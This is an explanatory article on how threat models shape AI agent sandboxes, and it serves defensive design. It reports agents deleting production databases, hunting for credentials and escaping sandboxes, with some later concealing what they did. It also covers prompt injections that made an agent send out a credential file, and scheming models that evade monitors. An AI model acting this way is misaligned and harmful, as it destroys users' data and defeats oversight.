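# Which threat model should drive the design of AI agent sandboxes: careless error, prompt-injected hijack or a scheming model

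## What are the three threat models, and what does a sandbox control?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code edit files, run commands and call online services on a developer's behalf. A wrong action can delete data or disclose a secret, so developers usually run these agents inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks, processes and credentials the agent can reach. How strict the sandbox has to be depends on the threat model, a statement of who or what may cause harm, what abilities they have, and which parts of the system are trusted.

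Designers of agent sandboxes mostly work from one of three threat models. In the first, the agent is helpful but careless. In the second, an attacker hijacks the agent by planting text that it reads. In the third, the AI model itself works against the people who run it, which researchers call scheming. Each threat model leads to a different design, and the designs differ in cost.

### How an agent acts

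An agent's language model only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, acts on that text. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes how the two interact. The harness builds a prompt from the user's request and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to take an action, such as running a shell command. The harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. A single task may take hundreds of these exchanges.

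Everything the agent reads therefore ends up in one prompt, whether it came from the user, a source file or a stranger's web page. As a result, the user's request and an attacker's text reach the model as the same kind of tokens (the small units of text it processes), according to *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Texas at Austin.

The shell is the broadest of the usual tools. Shell commands run with the permissions of the user's account, so an agent with an unrestricted shell can start any program the user can. An agent that also obtains credentials, such as a cloud key stored in a file, can change servers and databases on other machines, which file limits on the laptop don't cover.

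Suppose a developer asks a coding agent on her laptop to fix a failing deployment, the process that puts a new version of a program onto the company's servers. The agent can read the code repository and a file of cloud credentials, run shell commands, install packages (code that other people have published) and fetch web pages. It could plausibly use all of this access, because the fault may be in the code, an outdated package or the cloud settings, and the documentation is online.

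### Limits on reach and judgements on actions

A sandbox fixes in advance what the repair agent's commands can reach, and the operating system enforces that limit whatever the command is. A permission layer is the set of rules, human prompts or automated checks that decide whether a particular action may run. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, part of the Codex documentation, treats these as separate controls. The sandbox sets technical boundaries, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask before crossing one. Users can run Codex read-only, with write access to the project, or with no sandbox, and under any of these settings they can have it ask often, ask only at the boundary, or never ask.

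In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools read or write outside the folder where it started. Anthropic warns that this boundary is a permission prompt, so a shell command that the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. If the repair agent proposes a forty-line script and the developer approves it after reading the first three lines, the unread lines can also write anywhere the account can. Under an operating-system sandbox, the same script fails when it tries to write outside the project. So does any program the script starts, because child processes inherit the limits, as Anthropic explains in *Sandboxing*.

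A sandbox's protection depends on its settings, however, and the defaults can be surprising. Claude Code's sandbox limits writing to the working directory and network traffic to approved domains, but by default it lets commands read the entire computer except for certain denied directories. The repair agent's shell can therefore read the cloud credential file unless someone has denied access to it. The sandbox also covers only shell commands and their child processes, while the agent's built-in file tools are restricted only by the permission layer. When a command fails because of a sandbox restriction, the agent may retry it outside the sandbox if the user gives permission, unless the settings forbid this. Protection then depends on how carefully the user reviews that request.

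OpenAI has published an illustrative snapshot of how the two layers work together inside the company. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 went to an approval classifier, a model that decides, in place of a human, whether an agent's proposed action may run. It approved 713 and refused 7, though the refusal rate deserves little weight because the figures are illustrative. The classifier never reviewed the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox, so the worst they could do depended on where someone had set the boundary beforehand. Security engineers call that worst case the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a choice between supervising what an agent does and limiting what it can do, and reports that the company's engineers have put most of their effort into the limits.

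### The three threat models

A careless agent tries to do what the user wants but makes honest mistakes, such as taking a shared database for a private test copy, or takes overeager actions, which are steps toward the user's goal that the user did not authorise and would not approve. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases from Anthropic's internal incident log that closely resemble the deployment repair. In one, a deploy command failed a preliminary check and the agent ran it again with a flag that skips verification. In another, an agent met an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. Both steps look like competent problem-solving, and a tired engineer might take either.

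An attacker hijacks an agent through prompt injection, which means placing text in something the agent reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. The repair agent might look up an error message and open a page that tells AI systems to upload a "diagnostics bundle" that includes the credential file. The user has done nothing wrong, and the model had no harmful aim before it read the page.

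A scheming model pursues its own goals against its operators and hides this when it expects to be observed. As a repair agent, it would fix the deployment, probably well, and misuse its access only where it expected nobody to notice. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a related category, the "agentic insider threat", in which an agent passes its safety evaluations and performs correctly under monitoring, and the danger comes from training, with no outside adversary. This category is wider than scheming because it also includes an agent that has absorbed a subtly wrong version of its organisation's goals and goes astray only in conditions the tests never covered, without necessarily hiding anything. The survey concludes that no evaluation before deployment can detect the threat. This is true by definition, since the category includes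 only agents that pass, and it is no evidence that such agents exist. But a designer who assumes they do cannot use good test results to justify looser limits.

The table compares the assumptions on the points that most affect a design.

| | Careless agent | Hijacked agent | Scheming model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent wants | The user's goal, misread or pursued too far | The attacker's goal | A goal of its own |
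| Does it resist a refusal? | Sometimes: it may look for another route to the same result | Yes, if the attacker's text tells it to keep trying | Yes, though it may comply openly and wait |
| Does it adapt to the defence? | Only as part of solving the task | Yes: the attacker can study the defence and rewrite the text | Yes: the model can plan around whatever it knows of the defence |
| Does it hide? | No | If the attacker asks for it | Yes, when it expects observation |
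| Are failures in many copies correlated? | Partly: copies share habits but meet different situations | Yes, among copies that read the same planted text | Yes: copies share the same training and possibly the same goal |
| Which components stay trusted? | The user, the model's intentions, the sandbox and the permission layer | The user, the sandbox, and checks that hostile text has not reached | The operators, and software that the model cannot influence |

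As the entry on refusals for the careless agent suggests, even a well-meaning assistant may try to get around a refusal. Anthropic writes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task. Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a classifier to handle approvals, accounts for this. Each refusal goes back to the agent with an instruction to find a safer path and not to route around the block. After three refusals in a row or twenty in total, the harness stops the agent and calls in a human.

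The designs probably differ most in the last row. Anthropic's approval classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same family as the agent it checks. It is a reasonable second check against careless errors. It is also useful against hijacking, because Anthropic withholds tool outputs from it, so a hostile web page never reaches it directly. Its approval is less reliable if the agent is scheming, because a classifier with similar training could share the fault it is meant to catch.

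### Anthropic's two classifications

Anthropic's description of auto mode gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model. An overeager agent understands the goal but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve. An agent making an honest mistake misjudges how far the effects of its action will reach, for instance by treating a shared branch of the code as its own. These two causes correspond to the careless agent, and prompt injection corresponds to the hijacked agent. The misaligned model, which in the standard case pursues a goal of its own, corresponds to the scheming model, except that Anthropic's definition does not require concealment. Anthropic tuned auto mode's classifier to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because its internal testing had produced specific examples of them.

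The other classification, from Anthropic's account of containment, sorts threats by their source. In user misuse, a user directs the agent to do harm, through malice or carelessness. In model misbehaviour, the agent takes a harmful action no one asked for. This covers both the careless agent and the scheming model, although they call for very different amounts of distrust. External attackers reach the agent through tools, files or the network. This category is broader than hijacking because it includes conventional attacks on the software around the model, such as the proxy that filters network traffic.

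A malicious user fits none of the three threat models, because all three assume that the user's wishes are the ones that count. That assumption is sensible on a personal laptop, where a developer who wants to wreck her own company's deployment can switch the sandbox off or type the commands herself. Protection against her has to come from the company's servers and the limits on her account. A provider that runs many customers' agents on its own machines is in a different position. For code that Claude runs inside the claude.ai website, Anthropic describes its task as protecting its infrastructure from the agents and the customers from one another.

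One exercise at Anthropic was a borderline case between misuse and hijacking of an agent. In February 2026 an internal tester sent an employee a friendly email with a ready-made prompt to paste into Claude Code. Along with routine setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read the employee's cloud credential file and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The employee entered the instructions but meant no harm, and the tester, acting as an attacker, had written them. Anthropic counts the case as prompt injection. That seems right for sandbox design, since the employee had passed the attacker's text to the agent, much as a poisoned web page would.

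The US standards agency NIST divides the threats in a similar way but adds models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a model and can later trigger. Its January request for information (Federal Register, 2026) separates adversarial attacks on models, models with intentionally placed backdoors, and uncompromised models that still cause harm, for example by pursuing misaligned objectives. A backdoor serves an outsider's goal, as a hijacking does, but it is part of the model and can stay inactive during testing, so for sandbox design a backdoored model belongs with a scheming one.

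### Older roots

Computer scientists met all three problems, in other forms, decades before language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles. One was least privilege, which means that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. The first reason they gave was that this "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error", which also applies to a careless agent. They also recommended that access be refused unless a rule permits it, the idea behind today's allowlists. But they warned against confusing protection from mistakes with security. Many systems of their day had features that prevented mistakes but still let a determined user read everything stored in them.

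The hijacked-agent threat model goes back to a problem that Norm Hardy, a systems architect, described in 1988. His paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at the computing company Tymshare that had permission to write in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing file. When a user named that file as the destination for his debugging output, the compiler used its permission to overwrite the bills. Hardy attributed the problem not to a bug in the compiler's code but to its having authority from both the company and the user, with no way to keep the two separate. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use, so that a program handling the user's output would use only the user's authority.

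*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from the security software vendor Semgrep, applies Hardy's argument to AI agents and recommends capabilities for them too. The fit is good but incomplete, because the compiler in Hardy's example took a single file name from the user, whereas an agent takes in whole paragraphs of instructions, and nothing in the prompt reliably marks whose authority each sentence carries. Capabilities can still limit what a confused agent can access.

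Butler Lampson posed a harder problem, which is the closest precursor to designing against a scheming model. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to its owner. Wrong results leave evidence, but a leak generally leaves none. Total isolation would solve the problem, but he judged it impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system can carry a signal. He therefore assumed a trusted supervisor, the part of the system that controls all other programs, and asked what it must block. He listed stored files, legitimate outputs such as the bill for the service, and what he named covert channels, which are effects never meant to convey information, such as the load a program places on the machine. Because closing covert channels could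 take a lot of resources, he suggested a less demanding alternative of accepting some leakage and limiting its rate. The repair agent cannot work in total isolation either, because it has to send something to the cloud, and any permitted output could in principle carry more information than its reader expects.

### The insider analogy

Security teams have categories for insiders, trusted people who harm their own organization, and many now apply them to AI agents. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), separates unintentional insiders, who are negligent or have accidents, from intentional ones, who act for personal gain or out of a grievance. It counts an employee who opens an infected attachment in a phishing email as a case of accident, but practitioners often put that employee in a separate category. Aviv Nahum, head of the security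 company Above Security, lists insiders as malicious, careless, compromised or coerced (quoted in Alger, 2026, in Security Magazine). The careless agent then corresponds to the negligent insider, the hijacked agent to the compromised one, and the scheming model to the malicious one.

The analogy helps because all these insiders use access that someone granted them. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* reports comments from Rex Booth, chief information security officer at the identity-management firm SailPoint, who includes AI agents among insiders. He points out that malice, a simple mistake and a compromised account are hard to tell apart when the credentials are legitimate. The logs of the failing deployment would pose the same difficulty, because they might show only that the agent read the credential file and contacted an outside server.

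Agents differ from employees in other respects. CISA's malicious insider has a motive that colleagues may notice, such as a missed promotion, and can fear dismissal or prison. A scheming model would have no such history, and punishment would not obviously deter it. CISA's negligent insider generally knows the rules and ignores them, while an overeager agent may never have received the rule it breaks. A hijacked agent may also be easier to correct than a deceived employee, since a new session starts without the hostile text, unless that text was saved to a file or memory that the agent loads at startup. The largest difference is that all sessions of one model share the same training, so a flaw that appears in one may be present in all. One employee's treachery is weaker evidence about colleagues, because people differ in temperament and judgement.

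## How often does each kind of failure happen?

Most recorded agent failures in everyday use are careless errors. Researchers have found thousands of prompt injections on the web, but publicly confirmed losses from them are scarce. AI companies report little or no scheming by the models they deploy. Designers can't compare these findings as rates, because investigators counted different things, such as agent tasks, web pages and social media posts, and because some failures are much easier to notice than others.

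### Careless errors

Google DeepMind built a prototype monitor and used it to check a million coding-agent tasks (Shah and Flynn, 2026, *Securing the future of AI agents*). The monitor reviews the record of each finished task, classifies anything suspicious against a list of tactics that a rogue insider might use, and passes its findings to human reviewers. Most of the flagged events involved no adversarial intent. Often the agent had misinterpreted its instructions or been overeager to reach the user's goal.

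The finding carries some weight because DeepMind designed the monitor to look for scheming, yet most of what it caught was careless error. But the finding covers only flagged events, and Shah and Flynn don't say how many there were, so careless errors could have affected one task in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. They also don't break down the remaining flags, which might include injections, false alarms or scheming.

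Anthropic's internal incident log lists individual cases but gives no proportions. Besides the skipped deployment check and the hunt for other access tokens, it includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. Another agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live production database. When a user typed "cancel my job", an agent searched the jobs on the cluster and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, although it could have been a colleague's.

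Anthropic collected 52 real overeager actions to test its approval classifier. Each came from a session in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Anthropic says the set is small because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and a person has to capture and label it. The count therefore includes only actions that people caught. Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, so they probably approved some dangerous actions that nobody flagged later.

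The best-documented public case is the deletion of a database at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident of 24 April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it hit a credential mismatch, it searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. The agent used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway. The volume held both the production database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

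Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that Railway's interface carried out the deletion at once, with no way to undo it. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, but Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, though the steps for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Crane was writing about 30 hours after the deletion, when he had only a three-month-old backup to restore. Railway later recovered the data, so a record based only on Crane's account would have listed the loss as permanent.

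Crane calls the agent's explanation a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That fits an honest mistake about the deletion's scope, combined with an overeager decision to delete anything at all. But the explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because the model wrote it afterwards, in answer to an accusing question.

Other cases are less well documented. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum, the user johanstivenrengifo reports that the built-in agent, when asked to analyse a connection error, deleted the database, set up a new one and replaced the disk with an empty one. The old disk had held about 400 megabytes of backups of a production database. The post drew no replies, so only the user's account is available. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO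 NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent went on running commands. A Cursor employee reportedly acknowledged a critical bug in the feature that should have enforced the limit. Crane had a grievance against Cursor when he wrote this, but if he is right, the permission layer failed as well as the model.

In the best-known case of 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports that the incident first came to light on X and that the attention forced Replit to update the agent.

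### Planted text and actual hijackings

For prompt injection, the best counts are of planted text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. After a review to exclude pages that only discuss prompt injection, 12,075 injections remained on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Adding results from two services that scan internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387.

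Most of these texts pose little danger to a coding agent. The table lists the main purposes the researchers identified, and a single injection can have several.

| Purpose of the planted text | Injections |
|---|---|
| Corrupt the AI system's output, for example with random numbers | 8,469 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose visitors that are AI systems | 3,096 |
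| Replace the system's task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Make the system run a damaging command | 157 |
| Extract confidential information | 13 |

The sites' own operators wrote about four-fifths of the injections in the Common Crawl sample, many apparently to keep automated scrapers away. Only the last two rows resemble the attack on the deployment repair agent, and they account for about 1% of the total. The damaging commands included ones to delete every file on the machine or drop all the tables of a database. Of the 13 attempts to extract information, nine targeted the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and four targeted other secrets.

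Google's threat intelligence researchers reached a similar conclusion after searching monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. They used Gemini to sort the matches and checked the results by hand. Most of what they found was pranks, attempts to influence search results, guidance for AI summaries or efforts to deter AI visitors. A few pages tried to steal data, and several tried to make the reader's AI assistant delete files in ways that Google judged unlikely to work. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute number, so the increase may have started from a very small base.

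Both searches started from known phrases. A page that tells AI systems to upload a "diagnostics bundle" might not contain any of them, and a competent attacker has good reason to avoid them. The archives searched also exclude private email and private code repositories, which agents read. The counts are therefore a minimum for planted text. They don't measure hijackings, because planted text does no harm until an agent with useful access reads it and obeys.

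There is evidence that attackers use injection for gain. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports its first observed case of web content written to evade an AI system that reviews advertisements. The target was a content filter, not an agent with a shell and a credential file. Most of what is publicly known about agents handing over credentials comes from exercises such as Anthropic's internal test with the emailed prompt. Designers can learn from these exercises what happens once a skilled attacker reaches the agent, but not how often attackers try. Nobody has published a good estimate of that frequency.

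### Reports of scheming

Anthropic wrote in its 2026 account of auto mode that it does not currently see models pursuing their own goals in practice, though it tests every model it releases for this. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions of its internal coding agents over five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. No real session triggered the highest alert level, which covers coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate alerts, many of them from employees deliberately testing the system. The monitor also caught every incident that employees had reported on their own.

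Zero alerts in 20 million independent sessions would put the upper limit on the true rate of scheming at roughly one in seven million, at 95% confidence (about three divided by the number of sessions). But this limit applies only to scheming that the monitor would recognise. If the monitor would catch one case in a hundred, the limit rises to about one in 67,000 sessions. The monitor's agreement with employees' reports doesn't show how well it detects scheming, because a scheming model would be hiding from the employees too. The sessions also may not be independent, since many copies of one model could all behave well while waiting for the same kind of opportunity.

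Later evidence qualifies the companies' statements. By July 2026, OpenAI had taken a misaligned internal model offline while it built new safeguards, an episode thezvi discusses in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. The episode doesn't contradict the earlier count, because misalignment is broader than scheming, but the problems were serious enough to interrupt OpenAI's own use of the model.

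The most thorough outside assessment is the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. With access to the models' unedited reasoning, METR examined whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it robust against serious countermeasures. It expected that to change substantially within months. METR was judging what could happen rather than counting incidents, but its conclusion gives designers a reason not to treat the companies' clean records as proof of safety.

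METR's independence had limits. The companies could withdraw without public notice and remove confidential details. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. If these limits affected the published account, they would tend to make it milder.

Some agents hide what they have done. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention, and 25 of them combine overreach with some deception. An agent that oversteps to finish the user's task and then conceals it falls somewhere between the careless agent and the scheming model. These counts don't measure how common such behavior is, because METR selected the cases for their clear defiance of the user.

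The largest count of supposed scheming comes from Shaffer Shane and his co-authors at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, who collected 3.4 million posts from X between October 2025 and March 2026. Language models filtered the posts and scored the promising ones on a nine-point scale. The researchers counted 698 distinct incidents with a score of at least five, which they called "scheming-related". Of these, 516 scored exactly five, one scored eight and none scored nine. An incident could qualify through misalignment without concealment, so many of the 698 may be overeager actions rather than scheming.

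Even the highest-scoring incident happened in public. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected code that an agent had submitted, and the agent then published a blog post shaming him. Its owner later released the agent's instructions, which contained no explicit request for such a post. The post was manipulative and harmed the maintainer, but a sandbox that limited where the agent could publish would have stopped it.

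Monthly incidents in the same collection rose from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the first filter grew only 1.7-fold. More online discussion of scheming therefore doesn't explain the whole increase. Growing use of agents might explain it, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues couldn't check because they had no count of agent sessions.

Laboratory results are separate evidence from real-world incidents. In a 2026 update, Anthropic describes simulations in which models covertly changed code and helped users commit fraud, and states that these "are not real-world incidents". Even complete logs don't always reveal a model's motive. In 2026, an agent under test took real-world actions, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could not be certain when the agent had understood that the actions were real.

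### What the records leave out

A recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the chance that someone notices the failure and reports it. For careless errors, this chance is fairly high when the damage is large, because people soon notice a missing database. It is lower for a deleted branch that someone restores from a copy, or for a confidential script that sits unread on an outside website. Publicity also affects what gets recorded. Crane's post spread widely and Railway responded to it, while the forum user's similar loss got no response.

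Public incident databases magnify this effect because they rely heavily on news stories. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that journalists favour cases that are novel, emotive or deadly, and that technical failures of agents often have none of these qualities. The OECD's AI incident monitor also has a single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), for the think tank's whole study of nearly 700 cases. Counting entries would therefore measure news coverage rather than how often failures happen.

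Attack rates are also harder to predict than error rates, because attackers choose their targets. How often an agent mistakes a production database for a test copy depends on the model and the task, so last month's errors are a reasonable guide to next month's. Google notes that attackers weigh costs against benefits, that injection used to be difficult, and that compromised AI systems often failed to carry out the malicious action. More capable agents are worth more to an attacker, and automation makes attacks cheaper. A company can also change its own risk overnight by giving an agent access to payments or customer records, so a year without attacks before that change is weak evidence of the risk after it.

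Successful scheming would go unrecorded, because a model that misused its access only when nobody was watching would leave logs of ordinary work, much as Lampson's leaking program left correct results. The absence of reports is still reasonable evidence that coherent scheming has been rare so far. If current models had strong goals of their own, some would probably have pursued them clumsily, and tens of millions of monitored sessions should have exposed a few of those attempts. The absence of reports is weaker evidence about the next model, which may have different goals and be better at hiding them.

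The companies' figures also come from agents that already ran behind sandboxes, approval prompts or monitors. Those protections may be why the damage was low, so the figures can't justify removing them.

How strict a sandbox should be depends on expected loss, which is the frequency of a failure multiplied by its severity, so even perfect counts would not be enough to decide it. A weekly mistake that takes ten minutes to reverse may matter less than a single leak of the keys to every customer's data. Severity depends largely on the agent's access and on whether people can undo its actions. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway made volume deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, as they already were on its website. Agents will presumably choose the wrong volume as often as before, but a customer who notices within 48 hours can now get the data back.

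## What does a sandbox need if the agent is only careless?

If the agent is only careless, a sandbox mainly has to keep mistakes small and make them easy to undo. The designer lets the agent write only to its workspace, keeps snapshots, issues narrow credentials, separates test systems from production, and requires a check before irreversible actions. Barriers built to withstand a determined attack add little, because a careless agent doesn't search them for flaws.

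When something blocks its task, a careless agent may still try another route, often an ordinary command. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 77 of them, the harness restricted its own file tools but not the shell, so an agent that couldn't open a file with the file tool could print it with a shell command. Filters that match the text of commands fail similarly. A rule against `rm`, the usual deletion command, doesn't stop a Python script from deleting the same file. So even for a careless agent, the operating system has to enforce the limits, and they have to apply to files rather than to the wording of commands.

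### Limiting where a mistake can land

Limiting writes to the workspace prevents a large class of accidents. Zhong and colleagues found that 207 of the 290 reports described actual harm or a demonstrated attack, and that 42% of those involved harm outside the project folder. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", but the shell reads that character as the user's home directory, so the agent deleted the home directory instead. A sandbox that allowed writing only inside the project would have blocked the command and returned an error.

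The limit also interferes with legitimate work. Package managers write to shared directories, and in some of the reports a sandbox blocked test suites or builds. The harness offered to rerun the blocked command without the sandbox, and repeated offers led users to turn the sandbox off. For a careless agent, it is usually enough to allow writes to the few extra directories the task needs, such as the package manager's cache.

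File limits don't protect services on other machines, where the agent can do whatever its credentials allow. At PocketOS, the deletion would have failed if the token could manage only web domains, as its owner had intended. Agents can also choose overly broad permissions themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. A person should therefore decide the scope of a credential before the agent starts.

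Separating staging from production works only if the credentials are separate too. The PocketOS agent was working in staging, but its token also worked in production. If the two are separate cloud accounts and the agent has a key only to staging, it can't hurt customers by confusing one database with the other. The PocketOS token could also reach the backups, which should be kept in a third place that the agent's key can't reach.

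### Why undoing matters more than isolation strength

None of these limits stops the agent from damaging the files it is supposed to work on. The other 58% of the harms that Zhong and colleagues classified stayed within the project. In one report, a Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A micro-VM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, would have allowed the same deletion, because the agent needed write access to the project to do its job. A micro-VM adds protection against code that breaks out of a container, which a careless agent has little reason to attempt. Running the agent on a copy of the project inside a virtual machine does save the original, but the protection comes from having a second copy, which could just as well be kept in a folder the agent can't reach.

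How much harm a mistake does depends largely on whether a copy of the affected data exists. Where the outcome was known, Zhong and colleagues classed 40% of the harms as unrecoverable, including partial losses such as work that nobody had yet saved to version control. The user could easily reverse 31%, and the other 29% took substantial effort. The unrecoverable share of all mistakes is probably lower than 40%, because people are more likely to report a permanent loss than one they fixed in a minute.

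Git, the version-control system that most developers use, covers part of the need. It records only the files that developers add, and they usually exclude credentials, local databases and large data files. It also keeps its history inside the project, in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete. Developers can protect the history by copying it to a server where the agent can't overwrite it, but the excluded files remain unprotected.

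Zhong and colleagues built a Linux filesystem, YoloFS, to fill these gaps. It holds every change in a separate store until the user accepts it. After each command it takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can go back and try something else. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked like part of the task, and YoloFS held them for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and needed fewer interactions with the user.

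Snapshots have to outlast the session, because about one user in ten in the reports noticed the harm only later. Snapshots can't undo the leak of a secret or restore a database that the agent deleted on someone else's server. YoloFS therefore asks the user before an agent reads sensitive files. Other irreversible actions also need a check before they run.

### Auto mode as a check on risky actions

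Claude Code's auto mode, a permission layer tuned to careless errors, sorts actions into three tiers, as Anthropic explains:

- Tier 1 covers actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, along with whatever the user's own narrow rules allow. These run at once. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that lets any Python script run, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.
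- Tier 2 covers writing and editing files inside the project. These actions also run without a check, on the reasoning that the user can review them through version control.
- Tier 3 covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. These go to the approval classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model told to err on the side of blocking answers yes or no to whether it should block the action. If the answer is no, the action runs. Otherwise, the model receives the same material again, reasons through it step by step and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so few need the slower reasoning.

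More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as irreversible deletion, disabling logs, scanning for usable credentials and running production deployments. A few exceptions permit routine steps, such as installing packages that the project already lists. By default, the classifier trusts the working directory and the remote repositories configured for it when the session began. Administrators can also name the deployment environments that need protection and the identity a task may use, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. A user who wants to be certain that a particular action is blocked can write a deny rule, which applies in every mode according to Anthropic's documentation.

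Anthropic shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Otherwise, the agent might wrongly convince the classifier that the user had already approved an action. When Anthropic included the explanations and outputs, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When it showed the classifier only the tool calls, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

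Removing the outputs also removes facts that the classifier could use. If the agent cancels job "abc123", which the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. Anthropic has since restored some of this context. The classifier now receives the state of the repository before the agent runs a command that could discard uncommitted work, and information on whether the destination is public before the agent uploads code.

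When the classifier blocks an action, auto mode has the agent look for a safer path. This suits a careless agent, which is working toward the user's goal and can often reach it by an acceptable route, so a mistaken block usually leads to only one retry. If the classifier repeatedly blocks actions while the agent is running unattended, the program ends. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt, and auto mode prompted the user to choose the next step.

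### How often the classifier errs

Anthropic tested the classifier on tool calls from its employees' normal work, on the 52 real overeager actions that people had caught, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside. The table gives the error rates after each stage.

| | Routine calls wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Artificial data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
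|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 810 of the 850 wrongful blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common dangerous actions are. At an invented rate of one dangerous call in 1,000, 10,000 calls would include ten dangerous ones. The second stage would let through roughly one more of those ten and prevent about 800 wrongful blocks. Most developers would probably accept that for edits they can undo, but not for a production database.

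The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it rests on about nine misses out of 52 overeager actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. That interval accounts only for chance. The 52 actions also exclude any that no one noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to recognise too. Anthropic used the same 52 actions when it tuned the first stage, so the rate on new actions is probably somewhat worse. The 0.4% is much more certain, with an interval of 0.3% to 0.5%, though it describes only one company's employees.

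In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might overwrite the shared history. The request is related to that action but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version that gained more than it lost. These results come from a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's documentation, which still warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

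### How human reviewers compare

The alternative to a classifier is a person who approves each action, but people lose attention as they answer one prompt after another, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic now reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are harmless, so a high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they review a whole plan more carefully than a single command.

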